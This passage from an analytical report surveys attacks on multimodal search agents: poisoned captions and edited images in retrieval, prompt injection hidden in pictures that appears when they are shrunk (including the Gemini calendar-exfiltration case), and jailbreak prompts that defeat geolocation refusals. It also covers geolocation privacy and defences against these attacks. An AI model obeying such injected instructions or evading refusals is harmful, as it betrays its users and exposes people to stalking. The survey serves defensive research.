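Here r is the probability that the planted item appears among the results the agent reads, and c is the probability that the agent then gives the attacker's answer. If r is 80% and c is 70%, the attack works 56% of the time. If genuine pages outrank the planted one so often that r falls to 1%, the attack works 0.7% of the time with the same c.

Three studies from 2026 measured such attacks on systems that find pictures in a database and pass them to a multimodal model as evidence. In March, Edemacu and Shokri planted false captions and left the pictures unaltered. In August, Liang, Chen and colleagues edited a detail in a relevant picture and had no control over any text (*Vis-Poison*). In November, Ju, Chen and colleagues took pictures unrelated to the question and altered their pixels so that the retriever, which searches the database, ranked them highly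 (*FAIRP*). Those pictures contain no false claim about the subject, but they push useful evidence out of the results.

| | False captions (March) | Edited details (August) | Irrelevant pictures (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's aim | A chosen false answer | A chosen false answer | Any wrong answer |
| Access to the system's inner workings | None | None | The retriever and the model that writes captions |
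| Planted items per question | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| What the system searches with | Text | Text | A picture and text |
| Questions tested | 230 and 2,511 | 1,260 | 1,000 |
| Reported success | Up to 91.6% and 66.7% | 40.2% to 65.4% | 77.6% on average |

The success rates measure different things. Liang and colleagues counted a success when the retriever returned the edited picture and the model gave the attacker's answer. Ju and colleagues included only questions that the model got wrong without a search and right with an untampered search, so their percentage is higher than it would be over all questions.

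Edemacu and Shokri counted any answer whose exact words appeared in the planted caption as a success, which seems to have included some coincidences. In one setup, the retriever returned the planted caption for 40.4% of questions, but the reported success rate was 50.0%. The model saw only one retrieved entry per question, so the planted caption can't have caused all the counted successes. The 91.6% comes from a setup whose retriever found the right picture for only 15.2% of questions even before the attack.

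The loss of accuracy is a safer measure, and it was still large. On the smaller set of questions, the accuracy of the best setup fell from 59.6% to 41.3%. On the larger set, the same kind of attack cut the best setup's accuracy from 39.4% to 6.3%. Both setups used LLaVA, an early open model much weaker than current ones.

### Getting the planted item into the results

A caption can move a picture up the rankings because many systems score both together. Edemacu and Shokri describe the score as:

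score = α × similarity(question, picture) + (1 − α) × similarity(question, caption)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the picture counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to the question. If a new caption raises the text similarity from 0.4 to 0.8, the entry's score rises from 0.35 to 0.55, above a genuine entry that scores 0.5.

For the attack with edited pictures, Liang and colleagues instead started with a picture that was already relevant and changed only the detail that answered the question. In one of their examples, the question is how many toes a rooster has. A model captioning the picture attends mostly to the whole bird, so a change to the foot barely affects the caption or the ranking. The same model attends to the foot when answering the question.

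Planted pictures were harder to retrieve from larger databases. With GPT-5.4 writing the captions, the retriever ranked the edited picture first 89.1% of the time among 1,000 other pictures and 72.0% among 30,000, whereas a public engine indexes billions. The databases also consisted of everyday photographs, so an edited picture of a rare bird probably competed with few genuine pictures of the same bird.

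But searching a far larger collection doesn't necessarily protect rare subjects. A planted picture of the Eiffel Tower would compete with a huge number of real ones, but if the roadside chapel appears on only three pages, a planted fourth could easily reach the top results. Reverse image search may therefore be easiest to poison on the long-tail questions where it is most useful.

Ju and colleagues used the largest database, with 481,782 entries, but they designed each planted picture using the retriever's own encoder. When they tested the same pictures on a different retriever, at least one reached the top three results for only 3% of questions. An attacker who can't inspect a commercial engine's encoder would probably have the same difficulty.

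All three groups planted their items in test databases, where every item was guaranteed to be indexed. On the public web, an attacker also has to get the search engine to find the page, index it and rank it above genuine ones. Engines use more than similarity to rank results, and they can remove pages they consider spam. The rates in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how well an attack would work against Google Lens.

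The systems in the March and August studies searched with text, so they resemble image search more than reverse image search. Only Ju and colleagues included a picture in the query.

False captions reach the results of live search engines when enough people share them, as Full Fact found with Google Lens, but a single attacker would have to get a false caption into the results without so many people sharing it.

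### Changing the answer

A planted picture often misleads a model even when the model can answer correctly from memory. Liang and colleagues asked six models the questions first with no evidence and then with the edited pictures. On questions that a model had first answered correctly, the edited picture led it to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average. The rate was 60.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64.9% for GPT-5.4.

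Across all the questions, edits that changed a colour succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for edits that changed the layout of a scene. The researchers tested only edits that had passed an automatic check, and the model that ran the check also judged whether the attack had worked. Both choices probably raised the success rates somewhat.

Multiplying the two parts of the formula roughly predicts the attack's success rate. In the 30,000-picture COCO database, the best of the retrievers that compared text directly with pictures ranked the edited picture first 84.1% of the time. When GPT-5.4 received an edited picture, it gave the attacker's answer 70.1% of the time. The product is 58.9%, and the highest success rate measured for GPT-5.4 with these retrievers was 58.5%.

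Editing a picture can't change every kind of answer. Ju and colleagues found that 801 of their 1,000 questions were about facts that a picture doesn't show, such as the year a building was built. To change those answers, an attacker would more likely use a caption or a web page.

The paper's own attack mostly took away the benefit of searching. Averaged over four models and three retrievers, accuracy was 17.4% with no search, 30.4% with a clean database and about 17.2% with a poisoned one. Users may still trust an answer based on the poisoned database more than one given without searching, because it comes with search results.

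### Instructions hidden in pictures and pages

A model receives the user's request, the text of web pages and the contents of pictures as one long input. It has to distinguish the user's instructions from material it has found. An injection succeeds when the model treats something in that material as an instruction from the user.

The instruction doesn't have to be visible to the user, because shrinking a picture can reveal text that is hidden at full size. The software calculates each pixel of the small copy from a group of pixels in the original. An attacker can arrange the original's pixels so that they look like foliage or fabric at full size but form letters when averaged in the small copy.

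*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on real products. A user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for Gemini. The shrunken copy contained an instruction, and the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and the AI agent Genspark.

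The calendar theft depended on a setting that approved the agent's tool calls without asking the user. The researchers also had to tailor each picture to the way a particular product shrank images. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, December 2025) automated part of this work with software that adjusted the picture in response to the model's replies. Its attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for pictures that stayed the same.

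A less tailored version of the attack works mainly at very small sizes. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels and shrank them to four sizes. They counted an attack as successful when a model could report the hidden text in the small copy but not in the original. The table gives the average for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

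| Size after shrinking (pixels) | Hidden text became legible (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.8 |
| 128 × 128 | 17.7 |
| 224 × 224 | 6.9 |
| 336 × 336 | 5.6 |

An agent normally sees a user's photograph at a much larger size than any of these. Search-result thumbnails are closer in size, so they may be a more likely route for this kind of attack, though the experiment did not include them.

The test also asked the models what text they could see, which measures whether they can read the text, not whether they follow it. When web agents encountered the same pictures on a page, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction 67.7% of the time but took a related action only 4.0% of the time. GPT-4o took a related action 3.7% of the time. In the baseline condition, the action rates were 2.3% and 1.7%, so the hidden text accounts for only about five or six extra actions per model in 300 cases.

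A picture without words can also misdirect an agent. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes crafted pictures that make an agent choose and click an attacker's item on a page, for instance while shopping. The people who designed this attack had access to a model's inner workings, as did those who made the irrelevant pictures in *FAIRP*.

### How often agents follow injected instructions

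Recently measured attack success rates range from zero to 31%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers a wide range of models, some several generations old. The attack succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to a judge model, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. No model openly refused the injected instruction in more than 1.0% of runs, so an agent that resists an attack usually doesn't warn its user.

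The newest models do much better in their developers' tests. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked the browser agent of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 31% of the time, but that figure leaves out added safeguards, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks (3/129, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rates after 15 attempts were 2.0% against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

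A different model from the one the user chose may read the page. Anthropic says that when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the product can pass it to Opus 4.8, so the company's injection tests allow for this switch.

Comparing developers is harder. For GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found one published injection test, which used known attacks on connected services and gave a single score. VentureBeat found none for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

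All these rates are for prompt injection in general. The rate for instructions hidden in a matched picture could be higher or lower.

### Comparing independent sources

An agent that reads several results is harder to attack. Ju and colleagues varied the number of planted pictures in tests of a system that always read the top three results. In one setup, at least one planted picture always reached the top three. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one planted picture and 95.2% with three, probably because three could fill every place and leave the model with no genuine evidence.

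Liang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Giving the models three pictures instead of one lowered the attack's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%. But the two extra pictures came from a database of everyday photographs and were probably irrelevant to most questions. We can therefore infer little from this test about how a model would respond if it also saw a genuine picture of the same subject, which would contradict the edited one.

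The sources also have to be independent. Suppose an agent requires two pages to agree, and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting any one planted page accepted. If the two attempts are independent, both succeed 4% of the time. In practice, an attacker who gets one page into the results has probably learned how to add another, so the real chance is probably higher than 4%.

Searching with a second engine could help against altered pixels, since the planted pictures rarely fooled a different retriever. Edemacu and Shokri also propose that systems use several retrievers and look for disagreements. Using several retrievers would help less against a false caption that every engine has indexed.

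### Checking the picture and its caption

Poisoned captions are hard to detect because they usually describe the picture quite well. Edemacu and Shokri measured the similarity between pictures and their captions and found that true and false captions scored in nearly the same range. This is unsurprising when the false detail is something like a date, since "a chapel built in 1742" and "a chapel built in 1842" fit the same photograph equally well.

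The check also fails when the attacker changes only the picture. In *FAIRP*, the system writes an accurate caption for an irrelevant picture, so the caption and picture match. Liang and colleagues gave a forgery detector 180 edited pictures, and it blocked just 3.9% of them. Checking the captions for hidden instructions and false claims blocked only 22.8%, because many captions didn't mention the altered detail.

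Rewording the question also did little to stop the attacks. It reduced the caption attack's success rate in one typical setup from 40.1% to 37.6%. About 84% of the successful attacks in *FAIRP* still worked after the researchers reworded the question.

An agent that starts with a user's photograph can compare a match with the original, which it couldn't do in a text-only search. If an attacker plants a picture of the chapel with an extra window, the agent can spot the change by checking the user's photograph. This works only for details visible in both pictures, so it can't settle the year the chapel was built.

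Text that appears only after shrinking is easier to catch, because software can compare several sizes of the same picture. Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a detector that looks for text present in small copies but missing from the large one. It cut successful attacks from 43 to 17 out of 70 and rejected none of 70 clean pictures. When the researchers adapted the attack to evade it, ScaleGuard still cut successes from 17 to 6 out of 40. Ordinary blurring and compression made almost no difference.

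The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. A stricter judge counted only 15.7% of the original attack pictures as successful before the defence and 5.7% after it. ScaleGuard also examines ten versions of each picture, so checking ten thumbnails from one search would take 100 examinations.

A simpler measure is to show the user the same picture that the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or else show a preview of the shrunken copy. A preview helps with pictures the user uploads, but few people would inspect every picture an agent finds during a long search.

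### Treating retrieved text as data

A stronger defence prevents the agent from following any instructions in retrieved material. In a design called CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a plan before it sees any retrieved text. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads the text and extracts the facts the plan needs. Ordinary software tracks where each fact came from and checks each tool call against a set of rules.

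This separation makes agents less capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured this loss for teams of agents on 112 industrial tasks with no attacker present. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with margins of error of roughly 6 to 9 points.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL across the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
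| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

The researchers observed that stronger models tend to lose less, but the pattern is uneven. On another set of tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 66.0% with CaMeL across the team, while Fable 5 fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%, excluding its refusals.

This design may work poorly for visual search, because an agent often can't plan its second search until it has read the results of the first. For example, a crop may reveal a name that the agent then has to look up. The agent can't follow that clue unless the rules let retrieved names shape later searches, which leaves an attacker some influence over what the agent does.

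Developers can also add filters around an otherwise unrestricted agent. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5's browser agent against an attacker who could try 100 times in each environment, and found that improved safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. These filters let the agent change its plan, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore every injected instruction.

### Limiting what the agent can do

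An agent asked about a chapel doesn't need access to the user's calendar, and without that access it can't leak the calendar even if it follows instructions on a malicious page. For agents that need broader powers, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends checking every tool call against what the user has authorised and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions.

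Trail of Bits similarly argues that text inside a picture should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. In the calendar attack, a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to notice that the agent was about to send an email they hadn't asked for.

Search tools need limits too, because an agent can leak information through an ordinary request. A malicious page might contain instructions to put a private detail into a web address or to upload another of the user's pictures to a search engine. Software can block unfamiliar addresses and allow searches only with the picture the user chose or crops of it.

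These limits reduce the damage from an injection, but they don't correct an answer based on false content. An agent that can only read and reply will still give the wrong year for the chapel if it relies on a planted page.

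## What can these tools reveal about where a private photograph was taken?

The attacks described so far mislead an agent or turn it against its user. But an agent that does what its user asks can harm someone else, for example by working out where a stranger took a selfie.

A photograph can still reveal where it was taken after a social network removes the GPS coordinates from its EXIF data. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the location data stored with a set of test pictures. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 27% of them both before and after the change, so it was evidently working from the pictures themselves.

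### Broad clues and small details

A model can often work out roughly which part of the world a picture shows from the plants, terrain and building styles. A sign or an unusual object can then let it identify the exact location. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that o3 identified a particular church in Suzhou, China, from a photograph. When the researchers covered the church's steel cross, o3 could name only the city, which it worked out from the water and the skyline.

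A crop tool can reveal a location that the model would otherwise miss, because the decisive details can be very small. People overlook these details too. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph whose strongest clue is a small floor sign in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks. Their method, GeoTrace, has a model list the clues in a picture before it guesses, then narrow the location from country to street using text searches of the web. When Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km of the right place, it had cited signs in 69.2% of cases. When it got only the broad region right, it mostly cited the type of environment (79.7%), the plants (75.4%) and the climate (75.4%). These figures come from the model's written reasoning,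 which may not show what decided its answer, but the experiment with the covered cross supports them.

Several weak clues can also add up to a strong one. One photograph in the GeoTrace study showed the names of three chains, and the model identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas, that has all three. Suppose there are 10,000 shopping districts, and the chains have branches in 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 of them. If the chains chose their sites independently, we would expect just one district to have all three:

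10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1

Similar shops tend to cluster, so in practice a few more districts would probably fit.

### How close the models get

Luo and colleagues took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, including staged selfies near homes, and asked 13 models where each was taken. They also tested 268 people who had little experience of geolocation but could search the internet. This table shows some of the results.

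| | Answered (%) | Median error (km) | Within 564 m, all pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1 | 37.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 4.4 | 17.4 |
| o3 | 80.8 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 | 30.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The median errors cover only the pictures that a model answered, and the researchers removed outliers from the models' figures. This makes GPT-4o look very accurate, though it answered for only about one picture in eight. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts every picture. By that measure, the best models succeeded about three times as often as the non-experts. California's privacy law sets 564 m (1,850 feet) as the limit for "precise geolocation".

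Avoiding a recognisable background doesn't always hide a photograph's location. In 46 of the photographs, the main clue was a reflection, and o3's median error on these was 4.7 km. In one case it recognised the Century City district of Los Angeles from buildings reflected in a self-driving car's sensor. In 2019, a stalker in Japan found a singer's home without AI, partly from reflections in the singer's eyes.

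The photographs in the GeoTrace study were harder to locate in one respect, because they could come from anywhere in the world. With Gemini 3 Flash, GeoTrace placed 25.7% of them within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. The median error was 9.2 km, but the mean was 521 km because a small share of the guesses were thousands of kilometres off. With GPT-5-mini, it placed 17.0% within 1 km, with a median error of 28.9 km and a mean of 1,321 km. Each picture cost about 17 cents with Gemini 3 Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini.

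Someone who posts often gives a model many chances. If each photograph has a probability p of giving away its location to within 1 km, and the photographs are independent, then the chance that at least one of k photographs does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each photograph gives the attacker a 25.7% chance of a correct guess, the chance of at least one correct guess from five photographs is 77%, assuming the guesses are independent. Photographs of one neighbourhood share many of the same clues, so the real figure is probably lower. The attacker would also have to work out which guess is correct, though this would be easier if several guesses agreed.

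These tests may also understate the danger from someone who knows something about the victim, because the models received only the picture. A former partner may already know the city, and a stranger may learn it after identifying the person through face search. Either would then need the model only to find the location within that city.

### What reverse image search adds

The models in Luo and colleagues' main test had no tools, so much of this ability comes from the models themselves. GeoTrace searches the web, but with text queries rather than images. *GEO-Detective*, published in November 2025, provides the best evidence of what reverse image search adds.

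GEO-Detective is an agent that first estimates how hard a picture will be to place, based on clues such as landmarks and readable text. It then chooses from four methods:

- It can ask the model directly.
- It can reuse a prompt that worked on a similar picture.
- It can crop out the parts that contain geographic clues, which the researchers call segmentation.
- It can run a reverse image search with the whole picture or a crop, discard matches that don't look similar enough, and read the pages that carry the rest.

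Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 pictures from MP16-Pro, a collection drawn mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They reported the results by level of difficulty. Combining the levels gives these overall scores, in per cent:

| | o3, country | o3, city | GPT-4o, country | GPT-4o, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51.7 | 28.3 | 45.3 | 25.4 |
| With reverse image search | 50.7 | 30.4 | 51.9 | 25.5 |
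| With segmentation and reverse image search | 47.0 | 26.9 | 51.9 | 26.1 |
| Full agent | 53.8 | 30.1 | 42.4 | 22.3 |

Reverse image search made little difference to o3. It helped GPT-4o identify the right country more often, mostly on harder pictures. On those rated very difficult, its country score rose from 7.2% to 24.7%. But the search hardly changed how often GPT-4o found the right city, which matters more for privacy than the country.

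Adding segmentation to the search lowered o3's scores. In the detailed results, its country score on difficult pictures fell from 35.5% to 32.1%, although the paper's main text reports a rise to 40.4%. The score probably fell because a cropped roof or row of trees resembles roofs and trees in many countries.

The full agent raised o3's overall scores by about two points and lowered GPT-4o's by about three. It helped more clearly on difficult pictures, where the country score rose from 35.5% to 40.1% for o3 and from 20.1% to 26.6% for GPT-4o. But on easy pictures, GPT-4o's score fell by more than that, from 86.6% alone to 74.7% with the agent.

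The agent also made o3 guess more often. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6% on difficult pictures and by about a third across all 1,000 pictures. Most of the extra guesses were wrong. On the 349 difficult pictures, o3 answered "unknown" about 81 fewer times but named the right country only 16 more times. Assuming no "unknown" answer also named a country, wrong answers doubled from about 65 to 130.

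Even these modest gains may not carry over to private photographs. The test pictures came from a public site, so some searches may have found the same picture with its caption. The agent's stored prompts came from the same collection, so an overlap in photographers may also have helped it. On the 500 newer photographs from California, the agent brought no benefit. It named the right city for 20.6% of them, compared with 22.6% for o3 alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent struggles when clues conflict, as with an American house with British-style decorations.

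Other tools seem to help more with finding the exact spot. Luo and colleagues gave o3 another 50 pictures, taken from Google Street View. With image zooming and internet search, its median error fell from 6.42 km to 1.09 km. The area someone would have to search depends on the square of that distance:

area = π × distance²

By this measure, the tools reduced the area from about 129 square kilometres to less than 4. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from zooming and how much from searching.

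Text search alone had a smaller effect in Shi and colleagues' experiments. With it, GPT-5-mini placed 11.1% of pictures within 1 km of their true location, up from 7.6%, but the share within 25 km fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.5%. This makes sense if searching mostly helps the model look up names it has read on signs. GeoTrace's step-by-step method then raised the shares to 17.0% within 1 km and 48.4% within 25 km.

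### Police, journalists and stalkers

The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff have reportedly bought GeoSpy, a tool from the company Graylark that works out where photographs were taken. None of these studies tested GeoSpy, so their error rates may not apply to it. Wu and colleagues tested another commercial tool, GeoSeer, which identified the right city for 30.7% of pictures in a set without prominent famous landmarks.

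Police can use geolocation to find a kidnapped person or an abused child from the background of a picture, and journalists can use it to check where an event took place. A tool that is often wrong can still be useful for this work if someone checks its suggestions before acting on them. Without that check, police could go to the home of someone who has nothing to do with the case.

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), a report from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the dangers, including stalking and other covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent). Privacy International also warns that social media companies could make money from locations they infer from users' pictures, and that people may become less willing to speak or protest if any photograph can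 reveal where they were.

We don't know how often stalkers use AI this way. Stalking with technology was common before these models existed. Shi and colleagues cite a US Justice Department estimate of 2.7 million victims in 2019.

### Asking the model not to answer

A police officer looking for a missing child and a stalker looking for a former partner may send a model similar pictures and ask where they were taken. The model usually can't tell which of them is asking, so a rule against answering will block some good uses or allow some bad ones.

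Luo and colleagues saw this trade-off when they instructed models to refuse requests about sensitive photographs. With that instruction, o3 answered 0% of requests about the highest-risk pictures, down from 88%, but only 32% of those about harmless pictures, down from 100%. GPT-4.1 still answered 98% of requests about harmless pictures, but also 54% of those about the highest-risk ones.

A determined user can also get around refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that adversarial prompts raised the models' response rate to 100%. The user can instead switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

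The person sharing a photograph can instead put a visible notice on it. Zhang and colleagues added text saying that geolocating the image was prohibited. The GEO-Detective agent's "unknown" answers rose from 21% to 84% with o3, but only from 10% to 17% with GPT-4o. The notice is essentially a harmless prompt injection, so models that get better at ignoring instructions inside pictures may also ignore such notices.

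### Changing the picture

A defence that changes the clues in a photograph doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Hiding a clue may not be enough, because a model can often use others. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a street in Columbus, Ohio. Removing a Tiffany & Co. storefront from the picture didn't change the model's answer, but adding a plaque to José Martí, the Cuban writer, moved its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

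Their system is separate from the one of the same name by Wu and colleagues. It chooses the most revealing small clue and makes three versions of the picture, one with the clue removed, one with it replaced, and one with a false clue added. It then keeps the version that moves o3's guess the furthest. On 172 photographs from the California set, this lowered o3's city accuracy from 28.6% to 9.4%. Masking the same clue lowered it only to 25.4%, and blurring it to 24.0%. Part of the difference comes from choosing the best of three versions, but always adding a false clue also lowered accuracy much further than always removing one (to 13.2% against 22.1%).

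GeoShift, the defence that Shi and colleagues developed alongside GeoTrace, is designed to make the false clues consistent with one another. It picks a distant place with a similar climate and landscape, then edits several details in the picture to match that place. In one picture of San Diego, it changed a ship's name, the lettering nearby and the flag so that the scene appeared to be in Sydney. GeoShift reduced the share of pictures that GPT-5-mini located to within 1 km from 17.0% to 2.5%, while removing the clues reduced it to 10.9%.

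GeoCloak, a system from Wu and colleagues, repeatedly edits a photo and tries to work out where it was taken, stopping when its own model can no longer identify the country. It can also add faint noise designed to disrupt models' predictions. In the team's tests on 11 combinations of model and method, including an agent with tools, GeoCloak reduced average accuracy at identifying the city from 41.2% to 9.9%, while the better of two earlier noise-based defences reduced it to 19.7%.

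Wang and colleagues' main method alters a photograph so that it looks almost the same to people but misleads models about its location. It does this by adjusting the steps of a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They report that models then placed fewer than 5% of the pictures within 1 km of where they were taken.

A defence may work less well against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. The table compares how well the defences work with and without such an attacker. Each row comes from a different test, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

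| Defence | Ordinary attacker | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Instructions cut o3's answers on the highest-risk pictures from 88% to 0% | Adversarial prompts raised response rates to 100% in a separate study |
| Visible notice | The agent's "unknown" answers rose from 21% to 84% with o3, and from 10% to 17% with GPT-4o | Not tested |
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash located 3.8% within 1 km, down from 25.7% | 9.0% when the attacker could make three guesses |
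| GeoCloak (Wu and colleagues) | Five models averaged 11.1% city accuracy, down from 43.4% | 15.9% when told to disregard suspicious clues |
| GeoCloak (Xu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.8% on cities, down from 44.6% | Not tested |
| Diffusion-based edits | Under 5% located within 1 km | Reported to withstand image transformations and attempts to remove the changes |

The GeoShift figure for three guesses counts an attack as successful if any guess is right, so it somewhat overstates what an attacker would learn. But inconsistent edits are a weakness. In 65% of the cases where an attacking model found the precise location despite the edits, it had detected conflicting clues and rejected the false ones.

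In Wu and colleagues' test, an attacker who told the models to distrust suspicious clues lowered their accuracy on unprotected pictures from 43.4% to 41.6%, because the models sometimes discarded genuine evidence. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on protected pictures. Its city-level accuracy on such pictures rose from 6.4% to 11.3%, still less than half of the 24.5% it scored on unprotected ones. A larger model with more training might recover more of the lost accuracy.

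GeoShift took about 36 seconds and cost about 6 cents per picture with Gemini 3 Flash. GeoCloak, from Wu and colleagues, took a median of 8.3 minutes and cost a median of 32 cents. Both defences need the true location, and the versions that use commercial models send it to another company along with the original photograph. GeoCloak also works with open models that people can run themselves, though it protected photographs somewhat less well with them in that test.

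If the software gives several photographs of one place different false locations, such as Sydney and Lisbon, anyone who compares them can tell that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest giving all photographs of a place the same false location, but they haven't tested this.

The edits also falsify the photograph. This may not matter for a holiday selfie, but it would for a picture of a protest or a flood, where a changed street sign could mislead a fact-checker as easily as a stalker.

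## Can an agent find out who is in a photograph?

Suppose someone photographs a runner at a village race and asks an agent who she is. The agent could find her name in three ways:

| Route | What the agent relies on | How it could lead to the runner's name |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Her face | A face search engine finds her portrait on her employer's website |
| Exact match | Another copy of the photograph | The local newspaper ran the picture with her name in the caption |
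| Context | Other details in the picture | A crop shows race number 214, and the organisers have published a list of runners by number |

Face recognition works differently from ordinary reverse image search. *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) explains that the software detects a face, derives features specific to that face and compares them with a collection of pictures indexed by face. This lets it connect two photographs of one person taken years apart in different places. A multimodal model can also recognise some famous people without searching.

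Ordinary reverse image search sometimes identifies people too. For example, a crop of the England goalkeeper matched Jordan Pickford. It is most likely to identify celebrities, because the web has many captioned pictures of them. For an unknown runner, a visual match would probably show a different woman in similar clothes, captioned with the wrong name.

A rule against recognising faces blocks only the first route. In the other two, the model reads the name as ordinary text in a caption or a table of race results. To withhold the name, the model has to detect that repeating it would identify the person in the user's picture.

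### Google Lens and AI Mode

In August 2025 a journalist at Indicator, a publication about online deception, tried to identify people whose likenesses appeared in misleading TikTok videos. Google Lens often blocked searches with stills from the videos and displayed the message "Results for people are limited." AI Mode answered the same searches more often but made more mistakes. For example, it identified Jorge Ramos, a former Univision anchor, as CNN's Anderson Cooper, though they look little alike.

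The journalist then ran more than 100 tests to see whether AI tools could replace face search engines, which Indicator describes as usually more accurate but often unclear about ownership and privacy. The contrast between Lens and AI Mode comes from the earlier searches, which were too few to estimate an error rate. Google may also have changed both products since.

Limiting the search engine has one advantage over giving the model a rule, because the model can't repeat a name that never appears in the results. But the journalist was using Google's own products, and agents that get Lens results through an outside company such as Serper may not face the same limit.

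### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI held back face recognition from the start of ChatGPT's image features. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company was worried in 2023 about laws in some places that require consent to use biometric data (body measurements that can identify someone).

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or to identify people in public spaces by their biometrics in real time. Users also may not profile people or collect and distribute their private information without authorisation. These rules are aimed mainly at surveillance and don't plainly forbid asking who appears in a single photograph, so how the model responds to such a request depends largely on how OpenAI trained it.

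In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported training both models to refuse to identify a person from an image. Both refused every straightforward request in its tests. On adversarial requests, which tried to get around the rule, o3 responded correctly 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%, compared with 77% for the older o1. OpenAI didn't say whether the models could search the web during these tests.

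OpenAI's later published tests don't show what happens when a model has a photograph, a search tool and a request for the person's name. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that can browse the web and should not research personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. The model correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. The card's image tests cover subjects such as hate, extremism and self-harm, but not the identification of people, and OpenAI used the same set of image tests for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

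Anthropic's rule is broader. Its current developer guide, *Vision*, prohibits using Claude to name anyone in a picture and states that the model refuses such requests. As written, this appears to cover names found through a caption or race number as well as those recognised from a face, but the guide gives no test results. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also prohibits collecting biometric data without permission, "including facial recognition". *Updating our Usage Policy*, also from Anthropic, adds a ban on analysing biometric data to infer someone's race or religious beliefs. Similarly, Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* states that its Nova models will refuse to name individuals in pictures, documents or videos.

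Google's practice seems to vary by product, judging by how differently Lens and AI Mode treated the same faces in 2025.

### Does a privacy instruction stop an agent?

The best evidence on how search affects an agent's ability to identify people comes from text instead of photographs. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether agents could identify the speaker in an anonymous interview. They started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. A model wrote a fictional interview for each person using facts about them from public web pages, and Wen and Li then removed names and other direct identifiers. Agents with search could make up to ten web searches, with results from the forum filtered out.

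The five best setups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Some models succeeded mainly because of search, but three open models identified 15% to 28% of the people without it.

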